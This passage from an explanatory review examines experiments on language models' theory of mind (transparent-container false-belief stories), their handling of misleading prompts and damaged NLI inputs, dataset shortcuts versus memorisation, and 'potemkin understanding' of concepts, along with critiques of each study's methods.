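The researchers applied Ullman's four changes to the transfer task in three stories, about John's cat, Lucy's orange juice and Grace's chocolate biscuits, which made 15 stories including the unaltered versions. They recruited 757 native English speakers online. Each person read one story and answered one question about it, so about 50 people read each story. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered each story 15 times, each time in a new chat.

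In the transparent version of Lucy's story, she puts a carton of orange juice in a transparent plastic box and goes to school. Mia moves the carton to a glass-fronted cabinet and goes to work. Lucy comes back and enters the kitchen, not knowing what happened there while she was away. The question is where she will look for the juice.

The answer is the cabinet by Ullman's reasoning, because Lucy can see the juice there, and the study's supplement also treats this as correct. People "failed" a version if they tended to answer that the character would look where she had left the object. Strachan and colleagues describe the results as passes and failures but don't state a pass mark.

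| Version | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | passed | passed | passed |
| Transparent containers | failed | failed | did poorly |
| The object is on the furniture instead of in it, and the character looks around | failed | failed | did poorly |
| The character hears about the move in advance | passed | failed | did poorly |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | passed | no failure reported | passed |

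People therefore failed two of the four changes. Each of the 757 people read one story, and 152 of them read an unaltered one. Only 304 read a story with either of the two changes that people failed.

#### What the human errors mean

People did well when the character knew where the object was before coming home, either from being told or from having moved it, but badly when the character could find out only after returning. Strachan and colleagues point out this difference themselves.

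The wording of the question may explain this. Many people may have taken "when Lucy comes back home, where will she look" to mean where she will go first, before she has seen anything, since someone who can already see the juice has no need to look for it. On that reading, the plastic box is a sensible answer.

This defence of the models doesn't work in the version where Mia tells Lucy about the move in advance. Lucy believes her, so she should go to the new place first. People got this right and all three models did badly. This is the clearest difference between people and models in the study.

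Llama 2's results fit the rule that people look for a thing where they last put it. This rule gives the right answer for Mia, who moved the juice, but the wrong one for every version in which Lucy should know the juice has moved. GPT-3.5 had done even worse in Ullman's test, giving a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket, even though Mark had moved it himself.

The human control also has gaps. Strachan and colleagues asked only where the character would look. Ullman also asked where John thinks the cat is, and the original answer to that question is harder to defend once John has looked around the room. The human participants also did not read any unexpected-contents stories, such as Sam's. Pi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people struggle with the unexpected-contents task when the container is transparent, but it shows this only for the transfer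 task.

#### The dispute with the reviewer

In the published peer reviews, the reviewer who had asked for the variations objected that the models seemed much worse than people on the altered stories. The reviewer also said the paper didn't examine whether people went wrong in the same way or whether their errors reflected competence or performance.

Strachan and colleagues replied that the models' failures were hard to interpret, partly because people failed too and partly because the changes involve physical facts. A model might fail because it sticks to a familiar script or because it doesn't consider that people can see through glass. The reviewer had already objected that the original stories require physical knowledge too. For example, the reader has to understand that Sally can't see the marble from outside the room.

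The reviewer is right about what the story requires of someone who reasons it through. But a model can pass the original without reasoning about lines of sight, by naming the place where Sally left the marble. Passing the original is therefore no evidence that the model could handle the physical facts in the altered version.

The reviewer also offered a new story. Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out but doesn't. After Anna comes back, Beth moves them to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket, which is probably wrong, though the story doesn't make clear whether Anna was watching.

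The reviewer guessed that this story would also fool developmental psychologists who had read many similar ones and were skimming. Nobody would conclude from such a mistake that the psychologists lacked theory of mind, so it would be a failure of performance.

### Adding one missing step at a time

Pi and colleagues tried to find where the models' reasoning failed. In their method, SCALPEL, they take a story that a model gets wrong and add a statement of one step the reader would normally have to infer. If the model then succeeds, it had probably failed at that step before.

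In one of their stories, a transparent container of ice cream in a freezer has a label that reads "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. To answer "ice cream", a reader has to infer that:

1. People can see into a transparent container.
2. Somebody who reads the label also looks at the container.
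3. Somebody who looks at the contents recognises them.

The researchers used 14 such stories and ran each version of each story 20 times, which gave 280 answers per version from each model. The program drew words at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely word, so repeated runs show how strongly a model favours an answer.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
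|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" (starting point) | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| The container is "see-through" | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54.3% | 89.6% |
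| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what it says | not tested | 27.1% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. GPT-4's accuracy doubled when Anna looked at the container and rose to about 90% when she also recognised the contents. The order of looking and reading mattered little, so the gain doesn't depend on mentioning the container last.

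GPT-4 had also scored 90% on Kosinski's original version of this task, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because Kosinski counted whole stories. By a similar measure, GPT-4 solved 11 of the 14 stories in which Anna recognises the contents, or 79%.

#### Why 20% is not guessing

A model that guessed between two options would be right about half the time. In 280 answers, it would get about 140 right, with a standard deviation of

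√(280 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8.4

GPT-4's 20.4% means 57 right answers, about ten standard deviations below the number expected from guessing. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because 20 answers to the same story are not independent. Still, such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A low score on a question with two options shows that the model favours the wrong one. GPT-4 must have answered "jam", or the equivalent in another story, 80% of the time, or perhaps slightly less, because answers that matched neither option also counted as wrong. "Jam" is the right answer when the container is opaque, and GPT-4 gave that kind of answer about 90% of the time in Kosinski's tests. Making the container transparent therefore seems to have had very little effect on its choice.

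In the version where Anna has looked at the container, GPT-4 scored 40%, below the 50% expected by chance, so it still chose the label more often than the contents. GPT-3.5's best score, 54%, was close to chance. The extra sentence had removed its preference for the label, but it still couldn't reliably find the right answer.

#### Controls for length and for mental states

The sentence about recognising the contents supplies an inference, but it also makes the story longer and may put more text between the label and the question. It also mentions Anna's state of mind, which might make her thoughts more prominent in general. After seeing their main results, Pi and colleagues wrote two more versions to test these explanations. They ran them only on GPT-4, because the version of GPT-3.5 they had used was no longer available.

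In a control for length, Anna recognises what the container "says" instead of what is inside. The story is almost exactly as long, but GPT-4 scored only 27.1%, a gain of 7 points over its starting score. It gained 69 points when Anna recognises the contents.

This control isn't perfect, because it directs attention back to the label just before the question. That may be why GPT-4 did worse than when Anna only looked at the container. A neutral sentence, like the filler clauses that Qu and Gomes used in arithmetic problems, would have been a better test of length alone. But the version in which Anna only looks also has an extra sentence, and it gained just 20 points, so length can't explain most of the improvement.

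To control for the mention of a mental state, they had Anna "visualize" the contents. This helped GPT-4 considerably, but its score of 55.7% was still 34 points below its score with "recognizes". Somebody who has just read "jam" can visualise jam that isn't there, but can't recognise jam in a tub of ice cream. GPT-4's answers shifted in the direction the verbs' meanings would suggest, which is some of the best evidence in the study that it was using more than the mere mention of the contents.

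#### Removing an obstacle or supplying the answer

The rise to 90% has two possible explanations. Pi and colleagues suggest that the altered stories add auxiliary demands, which can hide an ability the model has. Keller and Eisenmann go further and attribute many of the errors to limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. They argue that a model that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it has more difficulty inferring that people can see what is in one.

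The results fit that explanation poorly. If GPT-4 had lacked knowledge about transparent things, the statement that anyone can see inside the container should have helped, but its score stayed at 20.4%. Stating that Anna looked and that she recognised what she saw did help.

The alternative is that the researchers supplied part of the ability they were testing. Inferring what someone knows from what they can see is a central part of theory of mind, and Ullman notes that young children can do it. Pi and colleagues accept that the step from looking to recognising is arguably crucial to theory of mind. Once a model is told that Anna recognises the ice cream, it has little left to work out about her beliefs. Similarly, a pupil who solves a word problem only after the teacher has written down the equation has shown that they can solve equations but not set them up.

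This second reading seems stronger, but it doesn't make GPT-4's success meaningless. GPT-4 did well both when Anna recognises the contents and on the original task, where the container is opaque. A model that always chose the label would fail the first, and one that always chose the contents would fail the second, so neither rule explains GPT-4's answers.

Pi and colleagues also point out that, with their added sentences, the stories were no more similar to Kosinski's than those of Shapira and colleagues were, so resemblance to familiar examples is unlikely to explain the improvement. They conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind. A sceptic could reply that GPT-4 had learned a more general pattern, that people who recognise something know what it is, but learning that pattern is hard to distinguish from knowing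 what "recognise" means.

#### No human scores for these stories

Nobody gave the SCALPEL stories to people, and some readers might well choose "jam". Anna reads the label and is then delighted, which suggests that the label pleased her. The writer must also have had some reason to mention the label. A transparent container from a freezer may also be too frosty for her to see what is in it.

If many people chose "jam" for such reasons, GPT-4's 20% would be much weaker evidence of a missing ability. The improvement from 20% to 90% would still show which sentence changed its answers, because both scores come from versions of the same story.

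### Newer models and published stories

None of the models in these experiments is newer than 2023, so the results don't show how the models of 2025 and 2026 handle transparent containers. Models have improved a lot since then, and the old error rates may no longer apply.

High scores from newer models would be hard to interpret, because the stories are public. Ullman printed all eight of his stories and warned that models might train on such examples without learning the principle. Strachan and colleagues published all 15 of theirs, and Pi and colleagues put their materials online.

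Memorising the exact text can't explain all of the models' earlier success, since GPT-4 also did well on new stories written for the studies by Kosinski and by Strachan and colleagues. Keller and Eisenmann describe another new set of theory-of-mind tests, on which GPT-4 did better than chance but about 10 points worse than people on every task. However, a model may already know the plot of a story it has never seen. The reviewer complained that all the new transfer stories in the original submission followed the same sequence, in which one person leaves, another moves an object and the first returns.

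A newer model might likewise have simply learned to name the contents whenever the word "transparent" appears, which would be as shallow as always naming the label.

A further change to the story could reveal whether a model always names the contents of a transparent container. Suppose a clear jar holds salt but is labelled "sugar". Anna can see the white grains but can't tell by looking whether they are salt or sugar, so she should believe the label. A model that always named the contents would answer "salt". To get both this story and the one about popcorn right, a model would have to take account of what the character can recognise by looking.

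## Misleading instructions and damaged text that models can still answer

In the story about the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 kept an answer that had become wrong. In other experiments, models kept giving the right answer after researchers removed or replaced something a person would seem to need. Researchers have given models instructions for the wrong task, deleted every noun from a text, or shuffled its words. Some researchers concluded from the models' success that the models did not understand.

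Most of these experiments use natural language inference, a task in which the test-taker reads a text, called the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from it. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true. Simpler versions have only two answers, "yes" (it follows) and "no" (it doesn't).

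### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 instruction templates for this task. Most of them put some text between the premise and the hypothesis.

| Kind of template | Example of the text in between |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
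| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." |
| Empty | (nothing) |

The models, which included GPT-3, learned from a few examples with correct answers just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. A person who understands instructions should do best with the instructive templates.

Some misleading templates worked well even without examples. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both when the template asked whether we are justified in saying the hypothesis and when it asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored only 52.7%. Another template contained only a complaint about inflections, the endings words take in some languages. Webson and Pavlick found it "difficult to imagine a human scoring 72%" with that template.

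They argued that good results with proper instructions are weak evidence of understanding if a model does equally well with absurd ones. The models did use the templates, since they did far worse with empty ones. They were also very sensitive to the answer words. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of one model, ALBERT, was 22 points lower when it had to answer "no" if the hypothesis followed and "yes" if it didn't.

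### The same instructions given to people

Webson and Pavlick had only imagined how people would respond, but two years later they and two colleagues tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They combined 22 of the templates, lightly edited, with sentence pairs to make 194 items, and at least three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each one. They excluded 93 of the 597 participants because they finished the study in about half a minute or less.

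Only each person's first question counted, so earlier questions could not give the task away. Four more questions checked whether participants could do the tasks. For the misleading templates, the researchers chose sentences for which the template's task and the inference task had opposite answers. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second sentence is "A female rabbit is called a buck". The template asks whether the two have lots of similar words. Someone who follows the template should answer "yes", while someone who does the inference task should answer "no".

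The table gives accuracy on the inference task for two of the templates. With the misleading template, a low score means the test-taker followed its instruction.

| Template | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: the complaint about inflections | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| Misleading: do the two texts have the same meaning? | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

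People did very well with the template that Webson and Pavlick had thought hopeless. The layout probably helped. In the irrelevant templates, the hypothesis was in quotation marks and followed by a question mark, and participants had to choose "Yes" or "No". A reader who assumes, as Grice would expect, that the experimenter is asking something sensible will take this to mean "Is it true?" People did worse with the empty templates, which had no question mark. Webson and Pavlick also found that punctuation strongly affected models when the template was irrelevant.

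So the models' success with irrelevant instructions is no evidence that they differ from people. The results with misleading instructions are better evidence of a difference. People usually did the task they were given, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 followed misleading instructions more often than the other models, though not consistently.

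The 100% scores in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. "Yes" was the right inference answer to all five items for that template, so a model that always answered "yes" would also score 100%. At least four of the ten misleading templates had this pattern, and at least four had the opposite one, so the average over all ten is a better guide than the score on any single template.

Even this part of the argument applies mainly to models that have seen no examples. In a small pilot study, Webson and colleagues gave each student 32 questions that all used the same template. After each answer, they told some of the students whether it was correct for the inference task. One of these students, whose template asked whether the second text paraphrased the first, soon worked out the intended task. Of two students asked about grammar, one eventually worked it out and the other stayed confused.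 A model that learns the inference task from examples despite a misleading instruction may therefore be doing what some people do.

The remaining finding is that a few models from 2023 and earlier often did a familiar task when asked to do another. They failed to follow instructions, but this doesn't show that they misunderstood the sentences. They had to judge the inference correctly to score well, unless the items could be answered in some easier way.

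### Words missing or out of order

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question about a passage was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When only the word "did" was left, the model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence had risen from 78% to 91%. People's scores on reading questions shortened this way fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100.

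The comparison is unfair to people because the procedure kept only shortened questions to which the model gave its original answer, so the model's score could not fall. A person's score would not fall either if researchers shortened each question only as long as that person's answer stayed the same.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, put the words of premises and hypotheses in random order, 100 times for each pair. For 98.7% of the pairs in MNLI, a large inference dataset, the model RoBERTa gave the right answer to at least one shuffled version. This figure means little on its own. Someone who guessed among the three answers would be right at least once with probability

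1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1

A more informative result is that RoBERTa solved, on average, 71% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had solved in their normal order. Two human experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled pairs, but Sinha and colleagues had selected only pairs that RoBERTa got right.

#### Human scores on damaged reading questions

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoided this problem by choosing questions at random. They damaged questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a passage, and gave people 200 examples of each kind of damage. The scores are F1, which combines precision P (the share of the words in the response that are in the correct answer) with recall R (the share of the words in the correct answer that are in the response):

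F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the response is "champion Denver Broncos", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the scale in the table.

| Damage | People | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Sentences in random order | 53.2 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Function words such as "the" and "which" deleted | 28.1 | 54.2 | 61.0 |
| Words of each sentence in random order | 10.8 | 26.5 | 29.3 |
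| Question deleted | 0.1 | 10.2 | 11.3 |

Both models scored higher than people on every kind of damaged text, partly because people could leave an answer blank if they found nothing plausible, whereas the models always chose a phrase. When the question is deleted, leaving a blank is sensible but scores nothing, while a model sometimes picks the right phrase by luck.

The workers may also have given up easily. With function words deleted, one question reads "NFL team represented AFC Super Bowl 50?", which a patient reader could answer because the passage still contains "AFC champion Denver Broncos defeated". People scored only 53.2 when the sentences were put in random order, even though each sentence was intact. The human score of 91.2 on undamaged questions comes from SQuAD's public leaderboard, so nobody knows how well these workers would have done on them.

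Some damaged text, like the scrambled question about Maria, is simply harder for people to read. Shinoda and colleagues also trained models to be unsure about damaged text. The models learned this without doing worse on normal SQuAD questions. But they did no better on questions from other sources, and sometimes did worse, so their confidence about damaged text was apparently not what limited their performance on those questions.

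### Answers hidden in the hypothesis

A model may also succeed on damaged text because the remaining text reveals the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed this by training a simple program on hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to judge whether they followed. The program still chose the right answer for 67% of the pairs in SNLI, another inference dataset, and about 53% in MNLI. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

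One SNLI premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses are:

- There are at least three people on a loading dock. (entailed)
- A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. (neutral)
- A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. (contradicted)

Paid workers wrote the hypotheses, and they took shortcuts. An easy way to contradict a premise is to add "not", so a program can learn that "not" usually signals a contradiction. Vague phrases such as "at least" suggest entailment, and a stated purpose suggests a neutral hypothesis. The sentences about the two dogs come from SNLI's instructions to its writers, and Gururangan and colleagues think this example encouraged some of these habits. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses.

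They measured how typical a word is of an answer by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, answer) = log [p(word, answer) / (p(word) × p(answer))]

A word's PMI with an answer is zero if the word is equally common with every answer. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions and "nobody" occurs only in those, its PMI with contradiction is log 3.

Such cues help explain why deleting words often does little harm. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted all the nouns from MNLI's test items, and BERT's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%. They treated this as evidence of a fault in the dataset. Reading both sentences and just looking for "not" can lead to the same answer on many of these items, so a good score doesn't show which of these a model's approach resembles.

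Cues of this kind also exist outside inference tasks. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) found that RoBERTa could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones 87% of the time without the nouns, down from 95% with them. One review became "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is nonsense but still clearly negative. On a paraphrase task, they found that RoBERTa correctly guessed the first missing noun in 34% of sentences when the other nouns were present and in 15% when those were missing too, so filling in the gaps may explain some of its success there.

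#### Whether models really use the cue

A model that takes a flawed test may not rely on the flaw. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) imagine a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if half of each question is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if the whole question is visible.

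To test RoBERTa, they selected items that a simple model could solve, presumably thanks to such cues in most cases, and edited the context so that the correct answer changed. One hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this, because she is walking an ox in a lush green field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis now follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

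RoBERTa mostly changed its answer correctly. On the 300 edited items from SNLI, its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailed. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success with half the input warns that a model might be ignoring the rest but doesn't prove it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up with more tasks and datasets, found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

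### Memorised questions or shortcuts

MNLI has been online for years, so a large language model may also be able to answer a damaged item because it memorised the original in training, much as it may have memorised a published false-belief story. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate memorisation from the use of shortcuts in eight large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

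They deleted one class of words at a time, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives or pronouns. In other versions they kept only the nouns and verbs, shuffled the words or removed the premise. To compare models that started from different scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (score after damage − chance) / (score before damage − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Random guessing would score 33.3%, so the model kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%.

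The researchers also corrected for default answers. When the text had no nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but it kept 49% after the researchers subtracted its general preference for each answer.

With the nouns removed from the text, the models that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. ANLI has fewer cues because its writers were trying to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though on a smaller sample.

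#### Tests of the two explanations

If memorisation explained why models can answer damaged items, they should cope better with items whose original text was in their training data. The OLMo models' training data are public, and the researchers searched an earlier version of the data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 72% of the premises in the first part of ANLI but only 21% of those in MNLI, although the models coped much better with damage to MNLI. Within each dataset, models were no more robust on items whose premises were found in the search than on the others.

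If the models used shortcuts, they should cope better with items that a program can solve from the hypothesis alone. This was true of three of the open models on MNLI. When the nouns were missing, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these items than on the rest. When only nouns and verbs were left, it lost more on these items than on the rest, though that damage deletes "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues in MNLI.

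#### Newly written items

The most direct test used 368 new items, most of them based on sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses in two styles. One style imitated MNLI and used negation in 39% of its contradictions, while the other avoided the known cues and used no negation in its contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended answer.

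| Damage to the new items | Kept on MNLI-style items | Kept on items without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns deleted | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs deleted | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The ranges cover all the models tested, though Grok did not take the test with only nouns and verbs. Each model showed the same reversal. No model could have memorised these items, so memorisation can't explain the pattern. Cues in the function words can explain it, because those words remain when nouns are deleted but not when everything except nouns and verbs is deleted.

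The models also solved 93–98% of the undamaged items without the cues, so they could evidently draw these fairly easy inferences when no such shortcut was available. Their success on damaged MNLI items is therefore better evidence of a flaw in MNLI than of any inability in the models. A stable score after a damaging change can be as informative as a drop after a harmless one, but it may reveal a fault in the test.

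The evidence has gaps. The volunteers saw only undamaged items, so the study has no human scores on the damaged ones. People too might learn to guess "contradiction" from a "not" after reading many MNLI items. Most of the new items had only one volunteer's label, and the hypotheses without cues were longer, so the two styles differed in more than their cues. The models available to the researchers only through a company's service showed the shortcut pattern on the new items but not clearly on MNLI, so they may have memorised MNLI.

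Models can also answer damaged questions from facts they have already learned. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of the models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions with passages of evidence. They found no useful cues in the wording of the questions. Yet the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance when the passages were removed, probably by relying on such facts. A doctor could also answer these questions without the passages, and that wouldn't mean the doctor was worse at reading the evidence.

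## Defining a concept correctly and then failing to use it

The experiments so far mostly compared answers to two versions of one question, but researchers can also ask two different questions about one concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out". It completed "Lies a lonely cat, sitting …" with "soft", although it also recognised that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out".

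Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call it potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, exams written for people may be poor tests of models.

### Why a short exam can test people

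An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this is usually enough to test people, because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways. Somebody who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

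Their formal version needs four definitions:

- An interpretation is a function f that labels every relevant string of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). For haiku, the strings include poems and possible definitions.
- The correct interpretation is f*.
- H is the set of all interpretations that people can have. Every member of H other than f* is a human misunderstanding.
- A keystone set S is a smallest set of strings with this property: if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

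#### A small exam on haiku

Suppose a haiku is a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people can misunderstand this in only three ways. An examiner has three poems.

| Interpretation | Poem A (5-7-5) | Poem B (5-8-5) | Poem C (7-5-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | invalid | invalid |
| The second line needs eight syllables | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | valid | invalid | valid |
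| Any three lines | valid | valid | valid |

No single poem is enough. People who accept any three-line poem or count only total syllables mislabel poem C, but someone who wants eight syllables in the second line correctly rejects it. That person mislabels poem A, so A and C together form a keystone set. A and B do not, because someone who counts only total syllables labels both correctly.

Now suppose a model has learned the odd rule that a haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables and doesn't begin with the letter W. If none of the three poems begins with W, the model passes the exam, but it would reject a valid haiku that begins with "Winter". Mancoridis and colleagues call a haiku misjudged in this way a potemkin. They say a model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation of a concept, f, matches the correct one, f*, for every x in a keystone set but f ≠ f*.

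#### When the exam also works for models

Let L be the set of interpretations that models can have. If L = H, a keystone set S for people is also valid for models. Suppose a model with interpretation f labels everything in S correctly. Since f is in L, it is also in H, so f = f* by the definition of a keystone set.

This proof uses only the fact that every member of L is also in H. Models need not share every human misunderstanding, as long as they have no misunderstandings that humans don't have.

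A single potemkin shows that the exam is invalid for models in general, because L covers every possible model. A failure by one weak model would therefore discredit the exam for every later model, even one that made only human mistakes. It seems more useful to ask whether an exam is valid for a particular model.

There are reasons to expect models to misunderstand things in ways that people don't. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models' internal mechanisms can support a kind of understanding, but that models, unlike people, use several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers behind the potemkin study, describes a model that he and others trained on street directions in Manhattan. 99% of the routes it gave were accurate, but the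 map they reconstructed from those routes had invented roads and diagonal streets across the city's grid. A taxi driver with such a map in mind would be unlikely to get 99% of routes right.

### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by testing seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already invested). They first asked each model to define each concept, then marked the definitions themselves and accepted 211 of the 224 (94.2%). They treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is.

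The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying:** The model decided whether an example was genuine. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games devised by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were overreacting.
- **Generating:** The model wrote an example under certain constraints. It might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
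- **Editing:** The model changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance, since guessing "yes" or "no" would get half the answers wrong. The published classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

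| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published potemkin rate | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answers, all domains | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The last three rows are simple averages of the seven models' wrong answers. The overall figure for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits. (The conference version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

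A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The complaint is partly fair, because doubling makes classification look like the models' worst task, although they gave fewer wrong answers there than in the other two. But doubling is a reasonable correction for guessing, since it gives the share of the possible margin above chance that a model lost.

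The post also halves the error rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled, so it understates the errors on these two tasks. GPT-4o's error rate for generating examples in game theory was 0.78, or 7 wrong out of 9, and 7 is odd, so it can't be double a whole number of errors.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could make these errors because it has a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, or because its ideas about the concept conflict. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven, o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether each text it had written was an example of the concept.

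They also devised an automated procedure for questions on any subject:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them.
3. It rewrites each answer to include a subtle error.
4. It grades the original and rewritten answers in separate prompts.

The model should accept its original answers and reject the rewritten ones, and any other verdict counts as a potemkin. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, A and B, where A's father's grandfather was the brother of B's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that A and B were third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it.

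The researchers doubled both sets of results. The table gives the shares before doubling.

| Model | Disagreed about its own examples | Gave an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| All nine models | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are internally incoherent. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better than the others, since these two produced about 60% of the disagreements about examples. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever disagreed with itself, yet it misclassified about 24% of the examples in the main experiment. It may have misunderstood the concepts consistently or written easy examples for itself.

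According to the LessWrong post, models trained to reason before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more consistent about their examples but no better at grading. The writer couldn't explain this. One possible reason is that the grader had to reject any answer with flawed reasoning, and a model that checks more carefully may reject more answers.

#### What the lower bound measures

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the grading procedure's result as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. If it accepts a bad answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true number of errors could be higher.

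But this is a bound on how often something goes wrong in at least one of the steps, and a small error rate at each step can produce a large total. Suppose that a model answers 85% of its questions correctly and also grades 85% of answers correctly. It will reject its own answer with probability

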